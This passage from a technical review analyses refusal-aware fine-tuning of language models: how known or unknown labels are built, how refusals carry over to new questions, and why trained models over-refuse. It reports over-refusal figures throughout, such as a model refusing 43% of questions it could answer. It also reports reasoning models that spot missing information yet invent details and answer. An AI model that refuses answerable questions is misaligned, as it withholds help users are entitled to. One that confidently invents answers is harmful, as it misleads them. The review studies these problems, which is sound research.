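The comparison used average precision, which is high when a model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but six of those wins were by less than one point. Three were by ten points or more, all with LLaMA-13B. On in-domain MMLU, for example, that model scored 68.87 with R-Tuning and 51.93 with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gap comes from a weak baseline, since the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 58.16 on the same test with ordinary fine-tuning.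 Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the larger model with poorly calibrated confidence.

R-Tuning scored lower on out-of-domain ParaRel with LLaMA-7B (74.61 against 78.08) and on out-of-domain MMLU with OpenLLaMA-3B. The MMLU result probably means little, because OpenLLaMA-3B answered only about a quarter of these four-option questions correctly, about the same as guessing. It therefore had little knowledge that any confidence value could identify.

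R-Tuning-U did surprisingly well given how it treats confident errors. It scored higher than the supervised version in all six ParaRel comparisons, but in only two of six on MMLU. Confident errors were presumably too rare in ParaRel to spoil the labels. R-Tuning-U also scored higher in all 12 comparisons with an ordinary fine-tuned model that answered each test question ten times and used the share of the most frequent answer as its confidence. Training on uncertainty once thus worked better than measuring it for every test question, and needed far less computation at test time. However, the comparison somewhat favours R-Tuning-U, because a share out of ten samples can take only ten values, which leaves many answers tied in the ranking.

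### Sampling with a threshold

A single answer is a noisy test of what a model knows, so later designs sample several answers to each question and call the question known if the share of correct answers reaches a chosen threshold. Zhu and colleagues give the general form, which replaces the training answer with "I don't know" whenever that share is below the threshold. They found that it leads to considerable over-refusal.

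The threshold for counting a question as known varies widely. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers per question and set it at 0.1, so one correct answer was enough. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten but set it at 1.0, so a single wrong answer made the question count as unknown. Their "Idk" (I don't know) dataset covers the 87,622 training questions of TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. Both groups used Llama 2 chat models.

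If the samples are independent, the chance that a question gets the label "known" is easy to work out:

| Chance that one sampled answer is right | One answer | At least 1 of 10 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | under 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | under 1% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99% | 60% |

Under the lenient rule, 40% of the questions that the model answers correctly only 5% of the time count as known, while under the strict rule, 40% of the questions that it answers correctly 95% of the time count as unknown.

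The labelling threshold does much the same job as the answer threshold in the scoring rule, which is how likely an answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving. A value of 0.1 suits a user for whom a false answer does a ninth as much harm as a correct one does good. A value of 1.0 suits only a user for whom a false answer does infinitely more harm than a correct one does good. Cheng and colleagues say they chose 1.0 for simplicity, and that a lower value would give a more helpful model.

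The two thresholds don't match exactly, because a model's accuracy over random samples can be lower than its accuracy in use. In the example with seven right answers and three copies of one wrong answer, the right answer is clearly the most probable, so a model that always takes the most probable answer would very likely get the question right every time. Cheng and colleagues tested most of their models in roughly this way, taking the most probable token at each step, yet their rule trains the model to refuse such a question.

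For known questions, both groups trained the model on a correct answer that it had produced itself, whereas R-Tuning uses the reference. For unknown questions they used a fixed refusal. Yang and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the information that a yes-or-no label throws away:

- In the confidence version, the answer to a known question opens with a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident".
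- In the multi-sample version, each of the ten samples becomes a separate training example. Correct samples stay as they are, and a refusal replaces each wrong one. A question with nine right answers thus appears nine times with an answer and once with a refusal.

They compared these three methods on TriviaQA, using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on 8,000 questions. With the plain threshold, the model refused 48% of the questions that neither it nor the starting model got right, and 10% of those that the starting model had got right. The multi-sample version raised these figures to 68% and 16%. Stating confidence in words gave 59% and 11%, which looks like the best trade-off.

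Training may explain why the multi-sample version refused so often. A model that fits its data perfectly would refuse a question with probability equal to one minus its correctness on that question. At test time it picks the most probable output, so it should refuse roughly when correctness falls below one half. The plain version's threshold is one tenth, so comparing the two versions tests a change in threshold as well as format.

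Cheng and colleagues also turned their labels into preference pairs, in which training raises the probability of one response relative to another. For a known question, the correct answer is preferred to a refusal, and for an unknown question, a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer that the model has given. In another version, they combined datasets built with all ten possible thresholds and put the threshold level in the instruction before each question. A user can then ask the model for more or less caution without retraining it.

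The labels have to come from the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on its own labels and on labels made for two other models. They then measured how often it either answered a test question correctly or refused one that its own labels marked as unknown. The total was 75% of questions with its own labels, 69% with Mistral-7B's and 62% with Baichuan2-7B's. Refusing every question would score 55%, so Baichuan2-7B's labels helped little. The lower scores may be partly due to the number of refusals in the training data, since both borrowed sets contained many more and made the model refuse more often.

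### What developers have disclosed

The methods above rely on a quiz that somebody else has written. Meta avoided this for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains. It states the principle that post-training should make a model "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. The procedure, which Meta calls a knowledge probe, has six steps:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
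2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

The questions come from the pretraining data, so the model was trained on every fact needed to answer them. On the data reading of "knowing", it should therefore answer nearly all of them. Meta instead used the usage reading, which depends on whether the model could produce the fact. The informativeness check presumably leaves alone answers that were already vague or were refusals. The method can also produce questions on any subject in the training text, whereas TriviaQA covers only what quiz writers find interesting.

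One weakness of Meta's probe is that the same model writes the questions, answers them and marks the answers. It marks them against a snippet of pretraining data, but the snippet can itself be wrong. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data contain contradictions and errors, and added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common. Outsiders can't reproduce the probe exactly because Meta's description omits how many answers it sampled and what it counted as "consistently" wrong. The description also omits how much the refusals helped.

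The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives more detail for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Without special training, Phi-4 almost never declined a question it couldn't answer, and would make up a name when asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. Microsoft ran it several times on trivia questions to estimate its chance of answering each one correctly. For each question, GPT-4o, a stronger model, then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and a bogus version of the question with its own refusal. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become the same question about an Edgar Greenwood.

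The fine-tuning set paired each question with the correct answer if Phi-4 was usually right and with the refusal if it was usually wrong. Every bogus question got a refusal, which requires no test of what Phi-4 knows, provided the question really has no answer. The refusals vary instead of repeating a fixed sentence, because the prompt let GPT-4o include relevant facts that Phi-4 might still know.

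Microsoft then built preference pairs without a threshold. If Phi-4 sometimes answered a question correctly, Microsoft ranked the correct answer above a refusal. If it sometimes answered wrongly, Microsoft ranked a refusal above the wrong answer. A question with seven right answers and three wrong ones therefore gave both pairs. The pairs used only the first five tokens of each response, perhaps because a refusal can usually be recognised from its opening words.

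The two example questions from earlier show how much the label depends on the design:

| Rule | Right 7 times in 10, with one rival answer | Same wrong answer 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | probably "sure" | "unsure" |
| R-Tuning-U | depends on the other questions | "sure" |
| Yang and colleagues, plain threshold | answer | refusal |
| Yang and colleagues, multi-sample | seven answers and three refusals | ten refusals |
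| Cheng and colleagues | refusal | refusal |
| Llama 3 | no refusal added | refusal |
| Phi-4, fine-tuning set | answer | refusal |

Every rule that checks answers against a reference labels a question as unknown if the model consistently gets it wrong. The rules differ on how to label questions that the model gets right most of the time.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Padding trains the model on the correct answer to every question it failed. There is evidence that training a model on facts it lacks makes it hallucinate more.

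Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, and then sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | Rule | Share of questions |
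|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | the most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | it is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | it is never right, but some random sample is | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is ever right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the others. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the Unknown facts made almost no difference. If it went on for 50 passes, until the model had memorised everything, they did real harm. A simple equation describes the accuracy on test questions:

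accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and after learning the rest it should fall to about 36.4%.

Some of the extra errors were on facts the model had known well. After 50 passes on Unknown facts alone, it answered 56% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98% for a model trained on MaybeKnown facts. A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), found a similar but smaller loss. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 13 points to 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed at about 95% when the training set contained only known facts. Self-distillation, which keeps the model close to its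 own earlier predictions, kept accuracy at about 92%.

Padding probably did little damage in Zhang and colleagues' work, because they trained for a single pass and the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found appears late in training. The padded texts also mark the new facts as unsure. However, the two studies' models and training settings differ too much to be confident of this. Someone who trains for many passes on padded data has more reason to worry.

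Replacement avoids the problem, and a comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that teaching a model to refuse unknown questions does less damage to what it already knows than teaching it the answers. They trained two versions of a model on the same 8,000 questions. For the quarter or so that the model didn't know, one version learned the reference answers and the other learned refusals. On 1,000 questions that the starting model had answered correctly, the version trained on reference answers got 88% right and the version trained on refusals got 96%.

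Training only on the best-known facts isn't ideal either. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model on HighlyKnown facts alone and another on MaybeKnown facts. At the best stopping point, the first scored 40.5% and the second 43.6%. Facts that a model gets right only some of the time seem to be valuable training examples, but a strict rule like that of Cheng and colleagues turns many of them into refusals.

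All of these studies used short questions with one answer, but real assistants write paragraphs that mix known and unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels individual claims as known or unknown. For each claim in a sample answer, a teacher model writes five questions, and the model in training answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The teacher then rewrites the sample answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

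Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 conversations and the Qwen 3 4B base model, whose knowledge covered 79% of the claims that required it. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, the model refused 4 of the biographies, and 36% of its claims were supported. After fine-tuning on the rewritten data, it refused 252, and 56% of its claims were supported, but its biographies contained half as many supported claims in total.

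They also ran a more controlled test, in which every training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Only the share of known claims in the answers changed:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Each training set contained the same number of refusals, but the model learned to refuse only when the other examples stayed within its knowledge. This suggests that adding refusals to an ordinary fine-tuning set may have very little effect if the other answers still require facts the model lacks. This was one experiment with one small model. The answers in the last row were also somewhat shorter, averaging 12.6 claims against 16.5 in the first, but length is unlikely to explain so large a drop in refusals, from 214 to 13.

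### How reliable are the labels?

Every design so far depends on deciding whether the model knows something. Yang and colleagues call their own method for this "far from perfect".

One source of error is the marking of the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues mark a reply correct if it contains the reference answer, which agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. A strict threshold makes the effect of marking errors worse, because a question is labelled unknown if even one correct answer is marked wrong for its unexpected wording.

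The phrasing of the prompt also affects which questions are labeled known. In the data of Gekhman and colleagues, the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown groups together hold 40% of the questions. A test that used one prompt and took the model's most probable answer would label every WeaklyKnown question unknown, and its label for a MaybeKnown question would depend on the prompt. Becker and colleagues ask about each claim in five ways, which reduces this dependence but takes much more computation. They also point out that sorting facts into known and unknown still leaves out partial knowledge, since a model may hold part of a fact or recall it only under some wordings.

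Other ways to probe a model's knowledge often give conflicting results. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six. One uses the probability of the answer, another uses the model's stated confidence, and a third adds "none of the above" to the options and counts that choice as a gap in knowledge. With Mistral-7B, stated confidence and "none of the above" agreed on 54% of questions in MMLU and 7% in HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

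Agreement of 7%, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues found, is far below what two coin tosses would achieve. The methods differ so much in how many questions they reject that one accepts most of what the other rejects. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from where the threshold is set, and it is weaker evidence of whether the methods would rank the questions in a similar order.

In their other test, which is harder to explain away, they applied each method twice to the same multiple-choice questions, changing only the order of the options, which should not affect what a model knows. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, the two verdicts matched on 61% to 97% of questions. Agreement was highest for methods that accept nearly everything, because their verdicts could rarely differ. Larger models did not always give more consistent results.

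The study is only indirect evidence about the labels in R-Tuning or the Idk dataset, because none of its six methods samples answers and counts the correct ones, and all its questions were multiple choice. It still gives a reason to test any set of labels by repeating the labeling procedure with small changes to the prompt. Developers could then leave any question whose label changes out of training.

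*Know the Unknown* (2024) avoids the difficulty by using questions about a supplied passage. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should abstain, even if the answer is stored in its weights. These labels are much easier to get right, but they train a model to detect that a passage lacks the answer, which may be a different skill from detecting that it can't recall a fact.

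## Does learned refusal carry over to new questions?

No training set can contain every question users will ask, so refusal-aware fine-tuning is useful only if the model also refuses new questions whose answers it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues concluded that R-Tuning achieves this. They call refusal a "meta-skill", an ability that doesn't depend on any one task and improves when the training data mix several tasks.

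The experiment behind this claim used a mixture of five datasets. Two were ParaRel and MMLU, and the other three supply a text with each question. HotpotQA asks questions about several documents, while WiCE and FEVER ask whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues labelled the questions "sure" or "unsure" in their usual way, trained three models on them, and tested the models on 10,000 questions from HaluEval, a dataset outside the mixture. The table gives the average precision scores:

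| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 75.7 | 80.4 |

The gains are small for two of the models, and HaluEval's test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *HaluEval* that they drew its question-answering items at random from the HotpotQA training set. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 training questions at random from the same set, which holds about 100,000. Unless they removed duplicates, about a tenth of the "unseen" test questions were probably in the training data, and the rest were of the same kind.

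The benefit of R-Tuning varied a lot between tasks in the mixture. It raised the score on HotpotQA by 10 to 16 points, but on MMLU it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning with any of the three models, and with LLaMA-7B it was almost 10 points worse. A refusal skill that didn't depend on the task should help more evenly. The single-task experiments on unseen subject areas are a fairer test of transfer, and R-Tuning did better in four of those six comparisons.

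Zhang and colleagues also tried questions that nobody can answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives. The R-Tuning models refused 87–99% of these, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But every question in these tests was unanswerable, so a model that was unsure about everything would have scored 100%. The models may also have reacted to the odd wording alone, since the training questions labelled "unsure" tended to contain less predictable text. Testing them on answerable questions with equally odd wording would help show whether they did.

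### Errors that look like knowledge

Whether refusal carries over may depend on how the model arrived at its wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned almost nothing about the subject, so it might say that a person called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. An associated hallucination draws on a real link in the training text. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he taught law, because the two names often appear together.

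They sorted a model's errors into these two kinds as follows:

1. They took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The facts covered fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.
2. The model completed each sentence, and they marked the answer right or wrong.
3. They ran the model again with attention from the person's name blocked. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to the place where the model predicts the next one, so blocking it largely hides whom the sentence is about.
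4. They measured how far this changed the model's probabilities for the next token.
5. They used the average change for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer with a larger change counted as associated, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after blocking, *M* is their average, and the sums run over all tokens. It is zero if hiding the name makes no difference.

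LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. Cheang and colleagues compared the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The states for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while the states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

To measure the overlap, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to tell correct answers from false ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best classifier reached 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. The model's probability for its own answer scored 0.86 and 0.49, so the model was about as confident in its associated errors as in its correct answers. The sorting rule probably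 explains part of this. Hiding the name can shift more probability when the model has put most of it on one answer, so the rule tends to classify confident errors as associated.

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse. One training set paired 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and kept the model's own answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. The other did the same with 1,000 associated errors. They tested each version on 200 new questions of each kind:

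- After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.
- After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

The first version refused associated errors no more often than correct answers, so its refusals on these questions were no better than random. Training directly on associated errors hardly helped. Cheang and colleagues conclude that refusal generalises only when the errors share an internal pattern the model can learn to recognise.

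If the first version's refusal rates held across all 12,293 questions, the model would avoid roughly 6,450 false answers and lose roughly 1,030 correct ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. But associated errors would rise from 16% to 43% of its false answers.

Associated errors make up a larger share of the errors about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues grouped people by how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. If the refusal rates were the same in the most popular group, associated errors would make up about three fifths of the false answers left after refusals. Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so a model could pass a test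 full of obscure names and still make many confident mistakes in use.

The evidence comes from two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and from short sentences about relatives and birth dates. The two models gave similar results. The refusal training was also light, with a single pass over 2,000 examples. Larger training sets might improve results on associated errors, and an AUROC of 0.69 suggests at least a weak signal to learn from.

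### What a surname can do

Researchers can't set the strength of an association in natural data, so in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They tied attributes to surnames, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The surname determined an attribute with probability *ρ*, and otherwise the attribute was random.

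They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on descriptions of 10,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people and to output "I don't know" for people who had not appeared in the descriptions. As *ρ* rose, the models refused fewer questions about other unfamiliar people. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people in the descriptions, and larger models did no better.

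The fall in refusals is partly reasonable. If a stranger's attribute follows the same rule and *ρ* is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, and many users would want that answer. But the training data set "I don't know" as the target for every stranger, and the models failed to learn it. A strong association evidently makes it harder for a model to distinguish people it has learned about from strangers with familiar surnames.

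Wang, Dong and colleagues found a related pattern in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on SimpleQA. They counted how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more confident the models said they were, and the more often ten attempts gave the same answer. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, methods of detecting false answers worked less well as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than chance where it was greatest. This part of the study did not include refusal training, so it only suggests that larger models would have the same difficulty learning to refuse.

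### Refusal that needs a reminder

A model may also learn to refuse only when instructed to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

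The model had seen prompts without the instruction throughout training, so their format can't have been the problem. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens only responses that a model already produces some of the time, and without the instruction this model may almost never have refused. Wang, Yang and colleagues give few details of this experiment, and a different training method might not have the same weakness. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

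They also report that caution learned on short answers carried over to long ones. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the biography requests in a test called FActScore. But the model could have learned this caution from other training questions that called for long answers, because it got no accuracy reward if such an answer contained even one unsupported claim.

R-Tuning also relies on a reminder, because a program adds the follow-up question to every answer at test time. The results therefore don't show whether an R-Tuning model would express doubt unprompted. The replacement version doesn't need the follow-up because it outputs a refusal instead of an answer.

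### Knowing and answering anyway

If an instruction is enough to make a model refuse, the model must already have some way to tell when it should. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that models usually do. They describe hallucination as a failure of control, in which a model carries signs that a question is unanswerable but answers it anyway.

They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of question: some with no definite answer, some about a passage that lacks the answer, and some that need several documents of which one is missing. Before a model outputs anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compare the highest score among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a refusal:

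Δ = best answering score − best refusing score.

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Δ is very nearly the sum of contributions from the model's components. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate open or closed. The important components, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose gates resisted this push. Components that steered the model towards answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that steered it towards refusing came later and were often too weak to reverse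 the decision.

When Nguyen and colleagues amplified these refusing components up to threefold, false answers to unanswerable questions fell from about 30% to 20%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32% to 42%. Raising the answer threshold has much the same effect. Before amplification, the models refused answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, which complicates the view that models are too eager to answer.

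Giving the components' separate contributions to a small classifier worked better than amplifying the components. The classifier made the right decision 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than the sign of Δ, and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. On two datasets it had not seen in training, it outperformed the sign of Δ by about 7 points on average. The separate contributions therefore contain useful information that is lost when the model adds them up.

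A later training experiment supports the idea that some models need little more than a push. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on a single maths problem. It asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the rate for the first minutes. One copy of the model, which they kept fixed, received an instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable. The other copy received only the problem, and training moved its predictions towards those of the instructed copy. For each token, the training loss was

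Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the uninstructed and instructed copies give to each possible next token *v*.

After ten updates on one payphone problem with a missing rate, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47%, although it no longer received the instruction. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. The test covered history and graduate-level science as well as maths. Training on the same problem with the rate restored brought no improvement. Ten updates on one problem can hardly have taught the model to spot missing information in history questions, so it must already have had most of that ability. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved much less, from 54% to 64%.

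In the experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, refusal still depended on the instruction, whereas Li and Gu specifically trained the model to behave the same way without the instruction as with it.

### Missing signal or missing control?

Cheang and colleagues attribute failed refusals to the lack of a usable signal, because a confident error and a correct answer look alike inside the model. Nguyen and colleagues think the signal is there but doesn't determine whether the model refuses. A model that lacks the signal needs outside information, such as from a search or a fact-checking tool, while one that has the signal but doesn't act on it may need only a little training or a better prompt.

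The explanations don't contradict each other as they stand, because the experiments used different questions. Nguyen and colleagues used unanswerable questions, as did Li and Gu when they measured abstention, and what was missing was often clear from the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues state that their account doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which Cheang and colleagues studied. The control explanation may also fit unassociated errors. The untrained model answered those questions wrongly even though the errors could be detected from its internal states, and it refused most of them after training.

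The disputed cases are therefore associated errors. A direct test would run the component classifier of Nguyen and colleagues on associated errors and on correct answers given with equal confidence. If the classifier could tell the two apart for people and relations it had not been trained on, the model would have a signal that it fails to use. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the missing-signal explanation would gain support, though a better classifier might still find a signal. A second test would use Li and Gu's method, with one unknown fact replacing the payphone call as the training problem. If the control explanation is right, the model would then refuse more of the questions that lead to associated errors without also refusing more of those it answers correctly.

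Current evidence only moderately favours the missing-signal explanation for associated errors, because the AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance and the earlier *Inside-Out* study found that a model's internal states can rank candidate answers better than its outputs do. The case for poor control is much stronger for questions with a visible gap.

### From unknown facts to other reasons for abstaining

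AbstentionBench, a collection of tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, can be used to check whether a model trained to refuse unknown facts also notices an outdated question or a missing detail. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, in six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of three maths and science datasets by deleting everything before the final question. Most datasets also contain answerable questions, which show whether a model refuses too often.

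A language model judges whether each response is an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. The main measure is recall, which is how often a tested model abstained when it should have.

Kirichenko and colleagues did not test a model trained with R-Tuning or a similar method, but they did test Llama 3.1 models, which Meta had trained to refuse questions about facts they consistently got wrong. These models did not stand out from the others, and going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to their average abstention. This is weak evidence about whether refusal carries over, because the study had no version of Llama without the refusal training for comparison.

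The other comparison followed Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on sample answers and then on preferences improved abstention in most groups. But on questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply during training on sample answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. If so, what the model learned about abstaining for other reasons did not carry over to a reason it had rarely seen.

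More accurate models aren't always better at abstaining. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers have changed since a model's training text ended, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often on questions they should have declined. But on maths problems with missing context, more accurate models tended to abstain more.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made abstention worse. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. Their intermediate steps often mentioned the uncertainty, but then filled in the missing details with invented ones, and the models gave a definite answer. When s1.1 was allowed to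 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

Later tests mostly gave similar results. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including newer Qwen3 and Olmo models, on questions from AbstentionBench and on school maths problems with one number removed. All seven were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The corresponding models without reasoning training were, as a group, better at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first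 quarter of their reasoning and then carried on, which fits the control explanation.

All seven models also abstained less reliably than people did. The comparison favours the people, because they first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free responses.

The pattern also appears in models that plan a robot's actions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests six models on tasks that a robot should not carry out as stated. On average, the models abstained on 41% of tasks that referred to a missing object, but only 3% of tasks where it was unclear which object the user meant. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect and more reasoning led to less abstention. GPT 5.4 is no longer OpenAI's latest model. Some newer models have low hallucination rates on factual questions, but that doesn't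 establish that they handle ambiguous instructions any better.

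## Why do trained models refuse questions they could answer?

In early work, models lost many correct answers after refusal-aware fine-tuning. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-chat initially got 45.05% of TriviaQA questions right ten times out of ten, which was their test for a known question. After training, it answered 28.57% correctly. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the two figures were 24.65% and 15.93%. Zhu and colleagues cite both pairs as falls in accuracy, but the starting figures are shares of known questions, not accuracies.

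The real loss was probably larger. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same starting model an ordinary prompt, it correctly answered 54.0% of questions on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts, but it suggests that training reduced the number of correct answers per hundred questions by about 25 on TriviaQA and 13 on Natural Questions.

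After training, the model refused 65% of the TriviaQA questions. It refused 84% of the unknown questions, as intended, but also 43% of the known ones. Without this training, when it was only instructed to reply "I don't know" if it lacked the answer, the model got 37.4% of all questions right, about nine points more than after training.

Larger models refused fewer questions they could answer. These refusals made up 19.2% of the test set for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 17.5% for the 13-billion version and 10.8% for the 70-billion version. Wrong answers rose from 6.0% to 8.7%.

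How many correct answers a model loses depends on the training method as well as the labels. When Cheng and colleagues trained on preference pairs built from the same labels, correct answers on TriviaQA rose to 39.3%, while refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6% of the test set.

Zhu and colleagues blame over-refusal on two conflicts in the training data, which they call static and dynamic. The number of refusals in the data also affects over-refusal, and it helps explain the effect of static conflicts.

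### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model can name the birthplace of one minor composer but not of another. The two questions look almost identical, but the training set pairs one with a city and the other with "I don't know", which creates a static conflict. The model has little basis for telling the questions apart, so it may learn to refuse both.

To measure how common such conflicts are, Zhu and colleagues took the list of numbers with which a model represents each question in its last layer. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For every question with a refusal label, they found the most similar question that kept its answer. The conflict rate is then

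refusal questions whose closest answered question is more similar than a cut-off ÷ all refusal questions.

Labelling questions by correctness alone produced substantial conflict rates, even with a strict cut-off of 0.97. Choosing examples by certainty as well lowered the rates.

Their theoretical explanation is that correctness can jump between two similar questions, while certainty changes smoothly. This doesn't work as stated, because both are smooth functions of the same probabilities, and the appendix gives a derivative for each. A simpler reason to expect the same result is that certainty depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on a fact the model may not have. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% on two similar questions and spreads the rest in the same way. Its certainty is the same on both, but its correctness is very different if A is right on only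 one of them.

Conflicting labels should make a model hesitate, but they don't explain why it would then refuse both questions instead of answering both.

### Too many refusals

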